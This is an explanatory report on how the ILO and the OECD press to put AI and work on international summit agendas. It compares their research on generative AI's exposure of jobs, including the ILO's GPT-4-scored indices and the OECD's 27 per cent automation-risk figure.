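# The ILO and the OECD as advocates for putting AI and work on summit agendas

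## Who are the ILO and the OECD, and why do they want AI summits to discuss work?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are intergovernmental bodies whose work includes studying labour markets and advising governments on them. Governments use both bodies' estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs, and officials from both have used the international AI summits to press for attention to work. The two bodies have different members and powers, and they argue the case in somewhat different terms.

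### What each body can do

The ILO, founded in 1919, is the United Nations agency for the world of work and has 187 member states. It is tripartite, meaning that governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations govern it jointly. Each country sends four delegates to the annual International Labour Conference in Geneva, two for the government and one each for employers and workers, and each delegate votes separately. The Conference adopts conventions, which bind only the countries that ratify them. The ILO's declared aim is decent work, meaning productive work with fair pay, rights, social protection and a voice for workers. It prefers to pursue this aim through social dialogue, which covers negotiation (including collective bargaining), consultation and exchange of information among governments, employers and workers.

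On 12 June 2026, delegates to the ILO's International Labour Conference adopted a convention on work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Le Poidevin, *UN labour organisation sets first international employment standards for gig workers*, Reuters, 2026). Its safeguards on automated systems cover transparency and workers' access to a review of decisions (ILO, *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention*, 2026). But the ILO cannot enforce the convention. Members can file complaints, which may lead to investigations, and workers may be able to sue a platform in countries that ratify the convention and write it into national law. The United States has often declined to ratify ILO conventions.

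The OECD dates from 1961 and has 38 member countries, most of them rich. India and China are not members. The OECD's staff collect data that can be compared between countries, and its Council, on which the member governments sit, adopts legal instruments. Some of these bind members, but the one on AI is a recommendation. It commits governments politically, and they are expected to do their best to follow it, but they have no legal duty to do so. Unions advise the OECD through the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) and companies through Business at OECD (BIAC), but neither group has a vote.

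When OECD ministers revised the AI recommendation in May 2024, Veronica Nilsson, TUAC's general secretary, welcomed the revision as a starting point. In TUAC's *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue* (2024), however, she complained that the ministers' general statement from the same meeting did not mention unions, collective bargaining or social dialogue. TUAC could only advise the ministers, whereas workers' delegates at the ILO would have voted on the text.

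### The summits and GPAI

The British government held the first AI summit, the "AI Safety Summit", at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable systems. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is to host the next in 2027. The agenda has widened, as the changing names suggest. The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, including secure and trusted AI and human capital development, the pillar most closely related to work (Free Press Journal, 2026).

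The OECD also has a standing forum on AI policy, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). France and Canada announced it in 2019, and it started in 2020 with fifteen founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. One of its four expert groups covered the future of work. Janine Berg of the ILO, who co-wrote its main study of generative AI and jobs, was a member, and Stijn Broecke of the OECD attended as an observer. People from the two organisations were therefore working on the subject together well before the Paris summit.

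The group's most practical project was *AI for Fair Work*. With Fairwork, an initiative of the Oxford Internet Institute, the experts revised the OECD's AI principles to give more weight to pay, working conditions, management and representation. They then applied the new version to Amazon's operations in Britain and to Sama, a company in Kenya and Uganda whose workers label data for AI systems. The summary in the OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* credits the exercise with significant improvements in pay, contracts and conditions at Sama. That account comes from the project's own side and concerns a single firm, and according to a disclaimer on the same page, neither GPAI's nor the OECD's members approved the reports.

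GPAI became part of the OECD's work after GPAI's members could not agree in 2023 on a new arrangement for hosting the secretariat. They extended the old one by six months, to 30 June 2024, and then considered either a secretariat outside the OECD or a new partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name (GPAI, 2024). They chose the partnership, and the OECD announced it at a GPAI meeting in New Delhi on 3–4 July 2024, with 44 countries taking part (OECD, 2024).

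Under the terms, all OECD and GPAI members take part as equals and decide by consensus, while the OECD supplies the secretariat and the rules of procedure. India, which is not an OECD member, therefore has the same standing in GPAI as the United States. Unions, business and civil society attend the main working body, the Plenary, as observers and have no part in its decisions. Membership has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*; new members must adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation and pay €20,000 a year.

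Three expert support centres, each funded by its own government, carried over into the new partnership: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and NICT in Tokyo. Each centre sits on the Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary. Each may also propose and lead practical projects, but only the Plenary can approve the use of the GPAI name on results. The Paris centre was the contact point for the future-of-work group, whose reports the OECD now keeps in an archive.

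### What governments had already agreed

The main international texts on AI addressed work before any summit did. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains what are usually called the OECD AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Council updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more broadly in May 2024. Under the current text, those who develop or use AI should respect internationally recognised labour rights, make people aware when they are dealing with an AI system, including in the workplace, and manage risks, including those to labour rights.

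Under provision 2.4, the fullest on labour, governments should equip people with the skills to use AI and take steps, "including through social dialogue", towards a fair transition for workers. The steps listed are training throughout working life, social protection and other support for people who lose their jobs, and access to new job opportunities. Governments should also promote responsible use of AI at work and try to ensure that the benefits are shared broadly and fairly. The provision sets no thresholds or deadlines and leaves each government to judge what a fair transition requires.

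In 2024 the G7 countries agreed a more detailed Action Plan on AI in the world of work, with six areas: skills; automation, productivity and fairness; privacy and non-discrimination; safety, health and autonomy at work; transparency and accountability; and social dialogue. They asked the ILO and the OECD to help them carry it out and to report on progress. The two organisations responded in 2025, during Canada's G7 presidency, with a joint document, the G7 Employment Working Group's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use*.

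The compendium sorts national measures under the six headings. French employers must consult employee representatives before they introduce technology that could significantly affect working conditions. British data protection rules let a person obtain human intervention when a machine alone has made a decision with serious effects. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements on risk assessment, data quality and human oversight. Germany's accident insurer for the construction industry uses an AI system to choose which sites to inspect, and 64 per cent of its visits now uncover violations. The United States entries mostly cover training, apprenticeships and lighter regulation.

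This information comes from the governments' own answers to a questionnaire, and the compilers warn that the list is not exhaustive. The German inspection figure is one of very few results in the document. Otherwise, it records that measures exist but not whether they work, so the two organisations end by asking for evaluations.

### The case for discussing work at the summits

Gilbert Houngbo, a former prime minister of Togo, has been Director-General of the ILO since 2022. He made the ILO's fullest case in *A moment of choice* (2026), his report to the June 2026 Conference. The report gives his own view and asks delegates for guidance. In it, he calls the treatment of work at global AI summits, including the Swiss one, "an important priority".

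Houngbo writes that AI regulation is limited and fragmented, with "scant attention" to work. Many ethics guidelines discuss work but seldom refer to international labour standards, the conventions and recommendations that the ILO has built up over a century. Houngbo thinks this gap matters most for surveillance, recruitment and automated decisions. It also matters for algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, assign, monitor or evaluate workers, which the standards in force when he wrote did not explicitly address. His complaint is less fair to the EU's AI Act, which has specific duties for employment, than to the OECD recommendation, which mentions labour rights twice but only in general clauses.

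Houngbo then argues from history that institutions decide who gains from a technology. Early industrialisation brought longer hours, displacement and stagnant wages, and the spread of information technology polarised labour markets. Productivity gains led to wider progress only later, with the help of labour institutions, social protection, trade unions and collective bargaining. If AI follows the same pattern, he argues, the time to shape these institutions is now, while firms are still deciding how to use it. This is an argument by analogy, and Houngbo admits that evidence on AI's effects is partial. He reads the ILO's own estimates as pointing more to changed jobs than to lost ones, so he stresses job quality rather than mass unemployment: work intensity, autonomy, monitoring, and the entry-level jobs in which young people learn a trade.

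Finally, he argues that no country can handle AI's governance problems alone, and that without common principles governments may enter a race to the bottom in labour protection. He describes the summits as places where countries have begun to align their priorities.

The OECD's argument starts with economic growth. The OECD (2026) announced that its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, would speak in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 about how the organisation helps governments, people and businesses in ["harnessing the opportunities"] of AI. Digital Watch's summary of the speech, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), opens with a possible gain in labour productivity of up to one percentage point a year over the next decade. It then covers infrastructure spending and the 61 per cent of global venture capital that now goes to AI firms. Similarly, the preamble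 to the 2019 recommendation treats trust as a condition for the spread of AI, and trustworthiness as something on which countries and firms can compete. On this reasoning, protecting workers is useful as well as fair, because people are more likely to adopt a system they trust.

The ILO's and the OECD's positions overlap a good deal. The OECD's provision 2.4 covers social dialogue and the fair sharing of AI's benefits, and Houngbo writes at length about productivity. But they differ on skills. The OECD provision puts training first, whereas Houngbo objects that many national AI strategies emphasise skills at the expense of the rest of decent work, and warns that training that doesn't lead to jobs can raise hopes and then disappoint them. Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference* reported that he opened the Conference by asking for productivity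 gains to reach workers through higher wages and stronger protections.

### Objections

The summit series began because governments wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. Ministers have little time at a summit, so anyone who thinks those dangers are the most urgent has reason to resent every added theme. The New Delhi declaration supports this worry, since security and trust is one of its seven pillars. The OECD took the opposite view in its preview of the New Delhi summit. It said that debates on AI governance often centre on frontier models, the most capable systems, and welcomed India's broader agenda for its attention to outcomes for people. This defends a broad agenda but doesn't show that safety lost nothing by it. A better answer is that work accounts for little of the widening. Without its human capital pillar, the New Delhi declaration would still have five other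 pillars competing with safety for attention, including science and economic growth.

Employers have a different concern, that labour law should be left to each country. Roberto Suárez Santos, secretary-general of the International Organisation of Employers, praised the platform convention because it "respects national legal systems" and lets each country decide who counts as an employee. His statement was about the convention and did not oppose discussing work at summits, but the same principle applies there. The G7 compendium also supports this principle, since the policies of seven rich democracies with a common plan still range from compulsory consultation in France to deregulation in the United States.

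Houngbo's warning about a race to the bottom is the usual reply, but he weakens it by giving no example of a country that has cut labour protection to attract AI business. He makes a stronger point about how firms buy AI. Employers often use ready-made systems from outside vendors. They remain liable for the results but may not understand the system's logic or biases, and the vendor may be largely beyond the regulator's reach. If the vendor is abroad, national labour law has little control over the system's design. A summit discussion would also leave parliaments' powers intact, because neither an OECD recommendation nor an unratified convention changes national law.

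One can also ask why summits should discuss work when the ILO exists. Employers and unions vote there, the platform convention shows that it can still set rules on algorithms, and its 2027 Conference will hold a general discussion on technology and decent work. *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), from the union federation IndustriALL, already presents the convention as a precedent for the wider debate on AI. Houngbo himself calls the ILO "uniquely placed" for the task.

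But the convention covers platform workers, not warehouse or bank employees whose shifts an algorithm sets. Most of the people who make AI policy also don't attend the ILO's meetings in Geneva. Singapore's minister for digital development and South Korea's science minister chaired the GPAI ministerial council meeting held alongside the New Delhi summit, and India's electronics ministry hosted it. The key projects that ministers wanted next include data on computing capacity, AI agents, a policy toolkit and the effects of AI on agriculture, but none of those listed in GPAI's summary (2026) is about work.

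## What do the ILO's studies of generative AI and jobs measure and find?

The ILO's main studies of AI and jobs estimate exposure, the degree to which generative AI could do or change the tasks in an occupation. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. Exposure is not a forecast of job losses. A typist's job can be highly exposed while typists keep working, because employers still have to buy the technology, make it work and decide that it is worth the cost. The ILO published its first estimate in 2023 and a second version in 2025, which its recent reports use.

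### The 2023 study

Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond produced the first version as ILO Working Paper 96. They later set out the same method and results for an economics journal in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2025). They began with ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, which has 436 detailed occupations and lists 4 to 14 tasks for most of them, 3,123 in all. Many national labour surveys use the same occupation codes, so researchers can combine an occupation's score with the number of people who work in it.

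The authors then asked GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, to score each task. They prompted it to act as a specialist in skills and AI, rate the task's automation potential from 0 to 1, and briefly justify the score. GPT-4 scored the tasks once for a high-income country and once for a low-income country. The two sets of scores barely differed, and the authors kept only the high-income one.

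The ILO researchers checked the scores by hand and found no bias in one direction. They then had GPT-4 score five tasks 100 times each. Cutting and washing hair averaged 0.06, and verifying financial documents averaged 0.73. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, never exceeded 0.05. This showed that GPT-4's answers were stable, but not that they were accurate. For accuracy, the researchers relied on earlier research in which GPT-4's ratings had come close to those of human AI experts.

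Next they calculated the average and the standard deviation of the task scores in each occupation, giving every task equal weight, and applied two rules:

- An occupation has automation potential if its average is above 0.6 and the average minus the standard deviation is still above 0.5. AI could do most of the tasks in such a job in place of the worker.
- An occupation has augmentation potential if its average is below 0.4 but the average plus the standard deviation is above 0.5. AI could do some of the tasks while the worker keeps the job.

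Occupations with a low average score and little spread count as unaffected. The authors called the remaining group, which has fairly high averages and a wide spread of scores, "the big unknown".

### A worked example: primary school teachers

ISCO-08 lists ten tasks for primary school teachers. Gmyrek and colleagues published the high-income scores for five of them.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Preparing lesson plans | 0.60 |
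| Teaching children individually and in groups | 0.30 |
| Planning and running sports, concerts and excursions | 0.25 |
| Maintaining discipline and good working habits | 0.15 |
| Taking part in staff meetings | 0.15 |

GPT-4's justification for the first score was that it could help draft lesson plans, but a teacher would still have to adapt them to the pupils. The five scores average 0.29, below the 0.6 needed for automation potential. Adding their standard deviation of about 0.17 gives 0.46, just short of the 0.5 needed for augmentation potential. Based on these five tasks alone, teaching would count as unaffected.

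Two of the other five tasks involve grading. If both scored 0.60, like lesson planning, the seven tasks would average 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and teaching would move into the augmentation group. One or two tasks can therefore change the category of an occupation near a threshold.

The wording of tasks also affects the scores. The authors had GPT-4 write its own list of ten tasks for each occupation, and these more general descriptions tended to score higher than the official ISCO-08 tasks, which the authors used for their results. The five GPT-4 tasks they published for teachers average 0.41, which is too high for the augmentation group.

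### What the 2023 study found

The study estimated the number of jobs in each category by combining the categories with national employment data. These data were detailed enough for 59 countries. For the rest, the study used coarser occupational data and the pattern in countries of similar income. The final estimates covered 189 countries and matched the ILO's employment totals for 2021.

About 75 million jobs, or 2.3 per cent of world employment, had automation potential, and some 427 million, or 13 per cent, had augmentation potential. The size of the "big unknown", the jobs that the authors could not classify, is less clear. It is 16.2 per cent of employment in the journal article's text but 9.1 per cent in its chart, and the chart's breakdown by country income fits the lower figure. Even at 9.1 per cent, these jobs outnumbered those with automation potential by about four to one.

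GPT-4 scored 24 per cent of clerical tasks above 0.75 and another 58 per cent between 0.5 and 0.75. No other broad group had more than about 4 per cent of its tasks above 0.75. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the occupations most open to automation included typists, travel consultants, bank tellers, data entry clerks and call-centre clerks.

Women hold a large share of clerical jobs, so the results differed by sex. Worldwide, 3.7 per cent of women's jobs had automation potential, against 1.4 per cent of men's. In high-income countries the figures were 7.8 and 2.9 per cent. Rich countries have more office work than poor ones, so automation potential covered 5.5 per cent of employment in high-income countries and 0.4 per cent in low-income countries. Augmentation potential varied less, from 13.4 per cent in high-income countries to 10.4 per cent in low-income countries.

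Despite the low figure for poor countries, the ILO study warns that AI might stop many clerical jobs from ever appearing there. Clerical work has been an important route into employment for women as economies develop.

News outlets gave the same study very different headlines. UN News' *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to complement jobs, not destroy them* led with augmentation, while Beebom's *Generative AI Can Automate As Many As 75 Million Jobs Globally* (2023) led with the smaller group of jobs that could be automated. The authors wrote that policymakers should not read the study "as a calming voice".

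### The 2025 index

In May 2025 the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute, NASK, published a new index as Working Paper 140. The team replaced the short ISCO-08 task lists with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national classification, which is more detailed and maps onto ISCO-08. They also surveyed 1,640 workers across all the major occupational groups and collected more than 50,000 assessments, according to Harrington in *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*.

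That would be fewer than two assessments per task if spread evenly over the Polish list. The team used AI models to extend the survey answers to other tasks and to settle differences between workers and experts, according to EUI's *ILO Working Paper*. Human judgement counted for far more than in 2023, but AI models still did much of the scoring. The published index covers 427 of the 436 ISCO-08 occupations, leaving out the armed forces and some catch-all categories, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which reuses the scores.

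The team also dropped the division into automation, augmentation and a large unknown. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, explain the replacement, which still uses the average task score and the spread of scores. Occupations with low averages count as "not exposed", or as having "minimal exposure" if a few of their tasks score moderately. The rest fall into four gradients:

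- Gradient 1 combines a low average with a wide spread. AI could do some tasks, while others still depend on people. Drivers and many sales workers belong here.
- Gradient 2 has a moderate average and a mixture of exposed and unexposed tasks.
- Gradient 3 has a higher average, and more of the job is open to automation. It includes accountants, software developers and economists.
- Gradient 4 has the highest average and a narrow spread, so nearly all the tasks are exposed. Most of its occupations are clerical, such as data entry clerks and payroll clerks.

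The first two gradients lean towards augmentation, and the fourth is close to the old automation category.

One worker in four has an occupation in one of the four gradients. The share rises with national income, from 11 per cent of employment in low-income countries to 20 per cent in lower-middle-income, 25 per cent in upper-middle-income and 34 per cent in high-income countries. Gradient 4 accounts for only 3.3 per cent of world employment, 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's, according to *Generative AI and Jobs*, Aix-Marseille University's summary of the study. In high-income countries, it accounts for 9.6 per cent of women's jobs and 3.5 per cent of men's.

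The ILO's press release for the index, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, emphasised that the most likely outcome was that jobs would be transformed, not replaced. The one-in-four figure is easy to misread, because most of the exposed workers are in the lower gradients. In a sample of 135 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues put about 17 per cent of employment in Gradients 1 and 2 and about 8 per cent in Gradients 3 and 4.

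The tasks, raters and categories all changed between 2023 and 2025, so the rise from 2.3 per cent with automation potential to 3.3 per cent in Gradient 4 does not measure AI's progress over that period. The ILO did attribute one difference to better technology, the increased exposure of some highly digital jobs in media, software and finance.

### Criticisms and the authors' replies

The scores measure what AI could technically do, and actual use differs. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) includes data on how people in South-East Asia use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Computing tasks made up the largest share of conversations. Office and administrative tasks made up a small share, although clerical jobs are the most exposed to AI. Claude's users are not typical of all AI users, but a 2026 survey of firms in Singapore also found that use was far below potential.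 Among those firms, 71.5 per cent had not begun to adopt AI, and only 3.8 per cent had built it into their core business.

The ILO's researchers have always acknowledged this gap, and they described the 2023 figures as an upper bound. That bound holds only for the technology of the time, because a more capable model can do tasks that GPT-4 could not. In their 2026 paper, Gmyrek and colleagues tried to measure one obstacle to adoption, the lack of an internet connection. In the 49 countries for which they had data on internet access, about 67 million of the 442 million jobs in Gradients 1 and 2 belonged to people without it. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3 per cent of those in Guinea-Bissau. Workers in the jobs most open to automation usually have access, even in poor countries. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that developing countries may feel the disruption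 from AI sooner than the gains in productivity.

The studies also don't estimate how many jobs AI might create, so their figures can't show whether total employment will rise or fall. The 2023 paper cited research finding that around 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in kinds of work that did not exist in the 1940s, but it did not try to predict what the next such jobs would be. The ILO is now working with the World Bank on an economic model that uses the 2025 scores and allows for wider adjustments in the economy, with Poland as the first case.

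Another criticism is that the ILO index uses Polish tasks to represent jobs worldwide. An accountant in Warsaw and one in Accra may share an ISCO-08 code but do rather different work. The ILO's researchers reply that most rival indices rely on American job descriptions, and that Poland's list is detailed, regularly updated and linked to the international classification. The choice of country seems to matter little for the ranking of occupations. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates, compared the ILO index with two American ones across 130 occupational groups and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But all three indices could be wrong about India in the same way.

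Gmyrek and colleagues concede much of this criticism. They used surveys from 46 countries that ask workers what they do on the job. Workers in developing countries did less analytical work and more manual or routine work than people in the same occupations elsewhere. When the scores were adjusted for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the exposure ranking, and Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that standard indices, including their own, probably overstate exposure in poorer countries. The size of the correction is uncertain, because some of the surveys date from 2012, and for many of the poorer countries they had to infer most of the task measures from answers about computer use.

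Different AI models give different scores when used as raters. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested how much this matters in Britain. On average, workers in the two most skilled groups of occupations ranked 37 percentile points higher for exposure than those in the two least skilled, and the gap was at least 31 points for each of the nine raters. The rankings of individual occupations were less reliable, partly because the sample contained few workers in some of them. The ILO's broad finding about office work is therefore more reliable than its exact ranking of any one job.

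The scores also become outdated as AI improves. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) addresses this by rescoring American occupations at successive stages of AI capability, which the ILO hasn't yet done for its index. The March 2026 paper on the digital divide added adjustments to the 2025 scores, and the ILO's study of South-East Asia was still using those scores in July 2026. In 2023 the researchers expected "the broad contours" of their findings to remain valid for some years, and clerical work was still the most exposed group in 2025. But that is weak evidence that the exact shares still hold, because AI systems have improved a great deal since the team scored the tasks.

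As evidence for its method, the paper cites American research in which demand for labour fell as the average exposure of a job's tasks rose, and increased as exposure varied more between those tasks.

### South-East Asia and young workers

The July 2026 study covers the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Nearly 80 million workers in the region, or 22.9 per cent, are in one of the four gradients, and 11.7 million of them are in Gradient 4. Singapore has the highest overall share, at 42.2 per cent. Women are again about twice as likely as men to work in Gradient 4 occupations.

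The ILO also tracked employment in the region's exposed occupations, which rose from about 66 million people in 2017 to 74 million in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, and 80 million in 2025. Growth in Gradient 4 slowed after 2022 but did not stop. The ILO found no evidence of large-scale job losses, but cautioned that AI's effect cannot be determined from these figures because the region's service industries and workforce were growing anyway.

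The data are also older than the study's date suggests. The 2025 total is an ILO estimate, and the newest national figures for exposure by occupation come from Thailand and Viet Nam in 2024. The data can rule out mass layoffs in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, but they provide little evidence about the effects of newer systems.

Young workers did worse in the Philippines and Thailand, where the share of employed 15- to 24-year-olds in Gradient 4 occupations fell markedly and their numbers in highly exposed clerical jobs dropped sharply. Viet Nam did not show the same pattern. But youth unemployment stayed at 6.9 per cent in the Philippines between 2022 and 2023, and fell from 5.1 to 4.6 per cent in Thailand between 2022 and 2024. Young people may have found other work or stayed in education, so the ILO calls the pattern an early sign that needs watching.

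The ILO's global report on youth employment followed in August 2026. Youth unemployment rose to 12.4 per cent in 2025, or about 67 million people, after a two-decade low in 2023 (Paul, 2026, *Global youth jobs in jeopardy as unemployment rises and middle-skilled work shrinks*). The ILO attributed part of the problem to a decline in middle-skilled jobs, including clerical, sales and manufacturing work, through which many people enter the labour market. It also warned that AI could intensify this trend (The Star, 2026, *Joblessness among the youth edges higher*). According to the ILO, 6.1 per cent of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the occupations most exposed to AI.

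Sara Elder, the ILO's expert on youth employment, told the German broadcaster DW that AI may be one cause of weak youth employment, but that slow job creation and employers' demands for more experience matter more.

Since 2023, the ILO's main message has been that AI will transform more jobs than it eliminates, but its warnings have become more specific. The 2023 study warned that clerical jobs might never appear in poorer countries. The 2026 paper on the digital divide calls this "white-collar bypass" and extends the concern to young people, who often start their careers in such jobs. According to *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026), the ILO's annual employment report in January 2026 also named AI as a risk to young jobseekers.

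## What does the OECD's research show, and why do its figures differ from the ILO's?

The OECD's best-known figure on technology and jobs is 27 per cent, the share of employment in the occupations at highest risk of automation. The ILO estimates that one worker in four has some exposure to generative AI. The two organisations used different methods, and their figures cover rather different groups of workers, although the percentages are similar.

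### The research programme

Much of the OECD's work on the subject comes from its programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), which began in 2020 with support from Germany's labour ministry. According to the OECD's *AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, the programme combines analysis and measurement with international dialogue and advice on employment, skills and social policy. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023) presents one strand of the research, case studies of firms that use AI. Another strand assesses what AI and robots can do. The programme is still running, with international conferences in December 2024 and in 2026.

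The OECD drew on this research for its *Employment Outlook 2023*, the edition of its annual labour market report devoted largely to AI. The report came out in July 2023, just over seven months after ChatGPT, but most of its evidence predates the chatbot. In 2021, experts supplied the ratings behind the 27 per cent figure, and the OECD surveyed workers and employers in early 2022.

### How the OECD arrived at 27 per cent

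The figure comes from a method that Lassébie and Quintini developed at the OECD in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022). They asked experts from several fields of AI research how far technology could automate each of 98 skills and abilities. They linked the ratings to occupations through O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that records how important each skill is in each job. An occupation's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 5, is the average rating of its skills, weighted by their importance.

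A job that needed only two abilities, which the experts rated 4 and 1, would score 2.5 if both mattered equally. It would score 3.25 if the more automatable ability were three times as important. Real occupations use many more abilities. Highly skilled occupations tend to score low because they require some abilities that machines still lack, even where AI can now do other parts of the work.

Green (2023) applied these scores to 2019 employment in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, the Outlook's chapter on employment. The highest-risk occupations, defined as the top quarter by score, accounted for an average of 27 per cent of employment in the OECD countries covered.

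News reports defined the highest-risk jobs differently. BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023) described them as those using more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities that experts considered easy to automate, and the South China Morning Post used the same wording. This definition does not appear in Green's chapter and would be hard to reconcile with the underlying study. Lassébie and Quintini found that only 18 to 27 per cent of the skills in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable. Since 27 per cent of the study's 98 skills is about 26, hardly any occupation could meet the newspapers' definition.

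The 27 per cent figure is a poor guide to the size of the risk because it is based on the top quarter of occupations, which will usually contain about a quarter of workers. If the experts had rated every skill one point higher, the same occupations would have ranked highest and the figure would not have changed. Differences between countries are more informative. The share reached 36.4 per cent in Hungary and 35.7 per cent in Slovakia, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OECD Warns "27% of Jobs at Risk of Disappearing Due to AI"*, while Green found the lowest shares in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Countries with more manufacturing and routine work tend to have higher shares.

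The 27 per cent figure covers robotics and other automation technologies as well as AI. Green explains that firms use the technologies together, so researchers can rarely separate their effects, and that AI is itself improving robots. The OECD (2023) was clear about this on its page for the Outlook, where the figure applies "when considering all automation technologies including AI", but its other publicity was less clear. The press release, *Job markets remain tight though inflation is hitting real wages* (2023), introduced the number with the words "taking the effect of AI into account". In their launch slides, *OECD Employment Outlook 2023*, Cormann and Scarpetta (2023) put the chart under the heading "The impact of AI on jobs and workers".

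Some newspapers then attributed the whole figure to AI. The South China Morning Post did so in its headline, and The Asia Business Daily wrote that one in four jobs worldwide was at risk of disappearing because of AI. The OECD's estimate did not cover the whole world, and Lassébie and Quintini had concluded that even the highest-risk jobs would not disappear completely. They expected employers to reorganise the work and the workers to need retraining.

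### The OECD and ILO figures compared

| | OECD: 27% | ILO: 25% | ILO: 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | 98 skills and abilities, linked to American job descriptions | Nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's job classification | The same tasks |
| Who scores it | AI experts, in 2021 | Workers, experts and AI models, for the 2025 index | The same raters |
| Technology | All automation technologies, including AI and robotics | Generative AI | Generative AI |
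| Countries | OECD members with data | World | World |
| What the number means | Share of employment in the quarter of occupations with the highest automation risk | Share of employment in occupations in any of the four exposure gradients | Share of employment in occupations where nearly all tasks are exposed |

The resemblance between the OECD's 27 per cent and the ILO's 25 per cent is a coincidence. Most OECD members are rich, so the ILO's estimate for high-income countries, 34 per cent, is a fairer comparison than its world average. Even then, the two organisations are counting different jobs. The OECD's highest-risk occupations are mainly in construction, mining, farming, fishing and forestry, followed by production and transport. The ILO's most exposed group is mostly clerical. A labour ministry would start retraining on building sites and farms if it planned around the OECD's 27 per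 cent, but in offices, where many of the exposed workers are women, if it used the ILO's 3.3 per cent.

Green's chapter also includes a measure of exposure to AI alone, which compares AI's progress between 2010 and 2015 with the abilities that jobs require. Business professionals, managers, chief executives, scientists and engineers are the most exposed on this measure, and cleaners and farm labourers are among the least. These results are closer to the ILO's finding that office work is exposed, but managers rank much higher than they do in the ILO's figures. The ILO puts a job in its top gradient only if AI could affect nearly all of its tasks, and a manager's job usually includes many that AI could not affect.

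Confusion between the OECD's two measures has persisted. In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, adopted a draft resolution on the OECD's work. The resolution, included in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), cites the 27 per cent in a paragraph on AI and employment. The next sentence adds that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. That growth was among highly skilled office workers, while the occupations at highest risk are mostly manual, so a reader could easily be wrongly reassured about the 27 per cent. The expert ratings were also five years old when the committee adopted the text.

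The OECD has begun to build a newer basis for such estimates. In 2025 it introduced AI capability indicators, which rate AI systems on five-level scales in areas such as language, problem solving and handling objects. In 2026 it published a paper mapping the indicators to occupations. Because the scales describe levels of ability, researchers can rescore jobs as AI improves, which they cannot do with a ranking that always puts a quarter of occupations at the top.

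### What workers and employers reported

For the Outlook, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Interviewers telephoned managers at firms with 20 or more employees, and workers from paid survey panels answered online.

The workers who used AI were mostly positive about it. Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* that about 80 per cent said it had improved their performance and 63 per cent said they enjoyed their work more. More than half reported better mental health. But about three-quarters said AI had made them work faster. Green and colleagues caution that a faster pace need not mean more stress, since nearly 60 per cent had gained control over the order in which they did their tasks, though about one in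 five had lost some.

The benefits were uneven. In finance, fewer than 40 per cent of women reported better mental and physical health, and the same was true of workers without a degree. People whose managers used algorithms to direct or assess them were among the least positive.

Workers were more worried about future pay than unhappy with their current pay. In the OECD's case studies, which covered 90 firms and 325 interviews, the wages of the workers most affected by AI had stayed the same in 84 per cent of cases and risen in 15 per cent. Yet 42 per cent of workers in finance and 41 per cent in manufacturing expected AI to lower wages in their industry over the next ten years, while 16 and 13 per cent expected a rise. The OECD's press release gave a higher figure, saying that three in five workers worried about losing their jobs and about as many worried about wages. The OECD's *Using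 AI in the workplace* (2024) later used the chapter's figure of two in five.

Three in five workers were worried about losing their job to AI within ten years. BusinessLIVE reported that about 20 per cent were very or extremely worried, so most of the worried workers chose milder answers.

These results probably make AI at work look better than it was. The researchers covered only two industries and questioned people who still had jobs after their employers had adopted AI, so they missed anyone who had left or lost work because of it. For the case studies, research teams could recruit firms through their own contacts, which may have favoured employers that had good experiences with AI. One Canadian manufacturer had left some easy tasks to its workers to give them a mental break from harder ones, but Green and colleagues doubt that all firms take such care.

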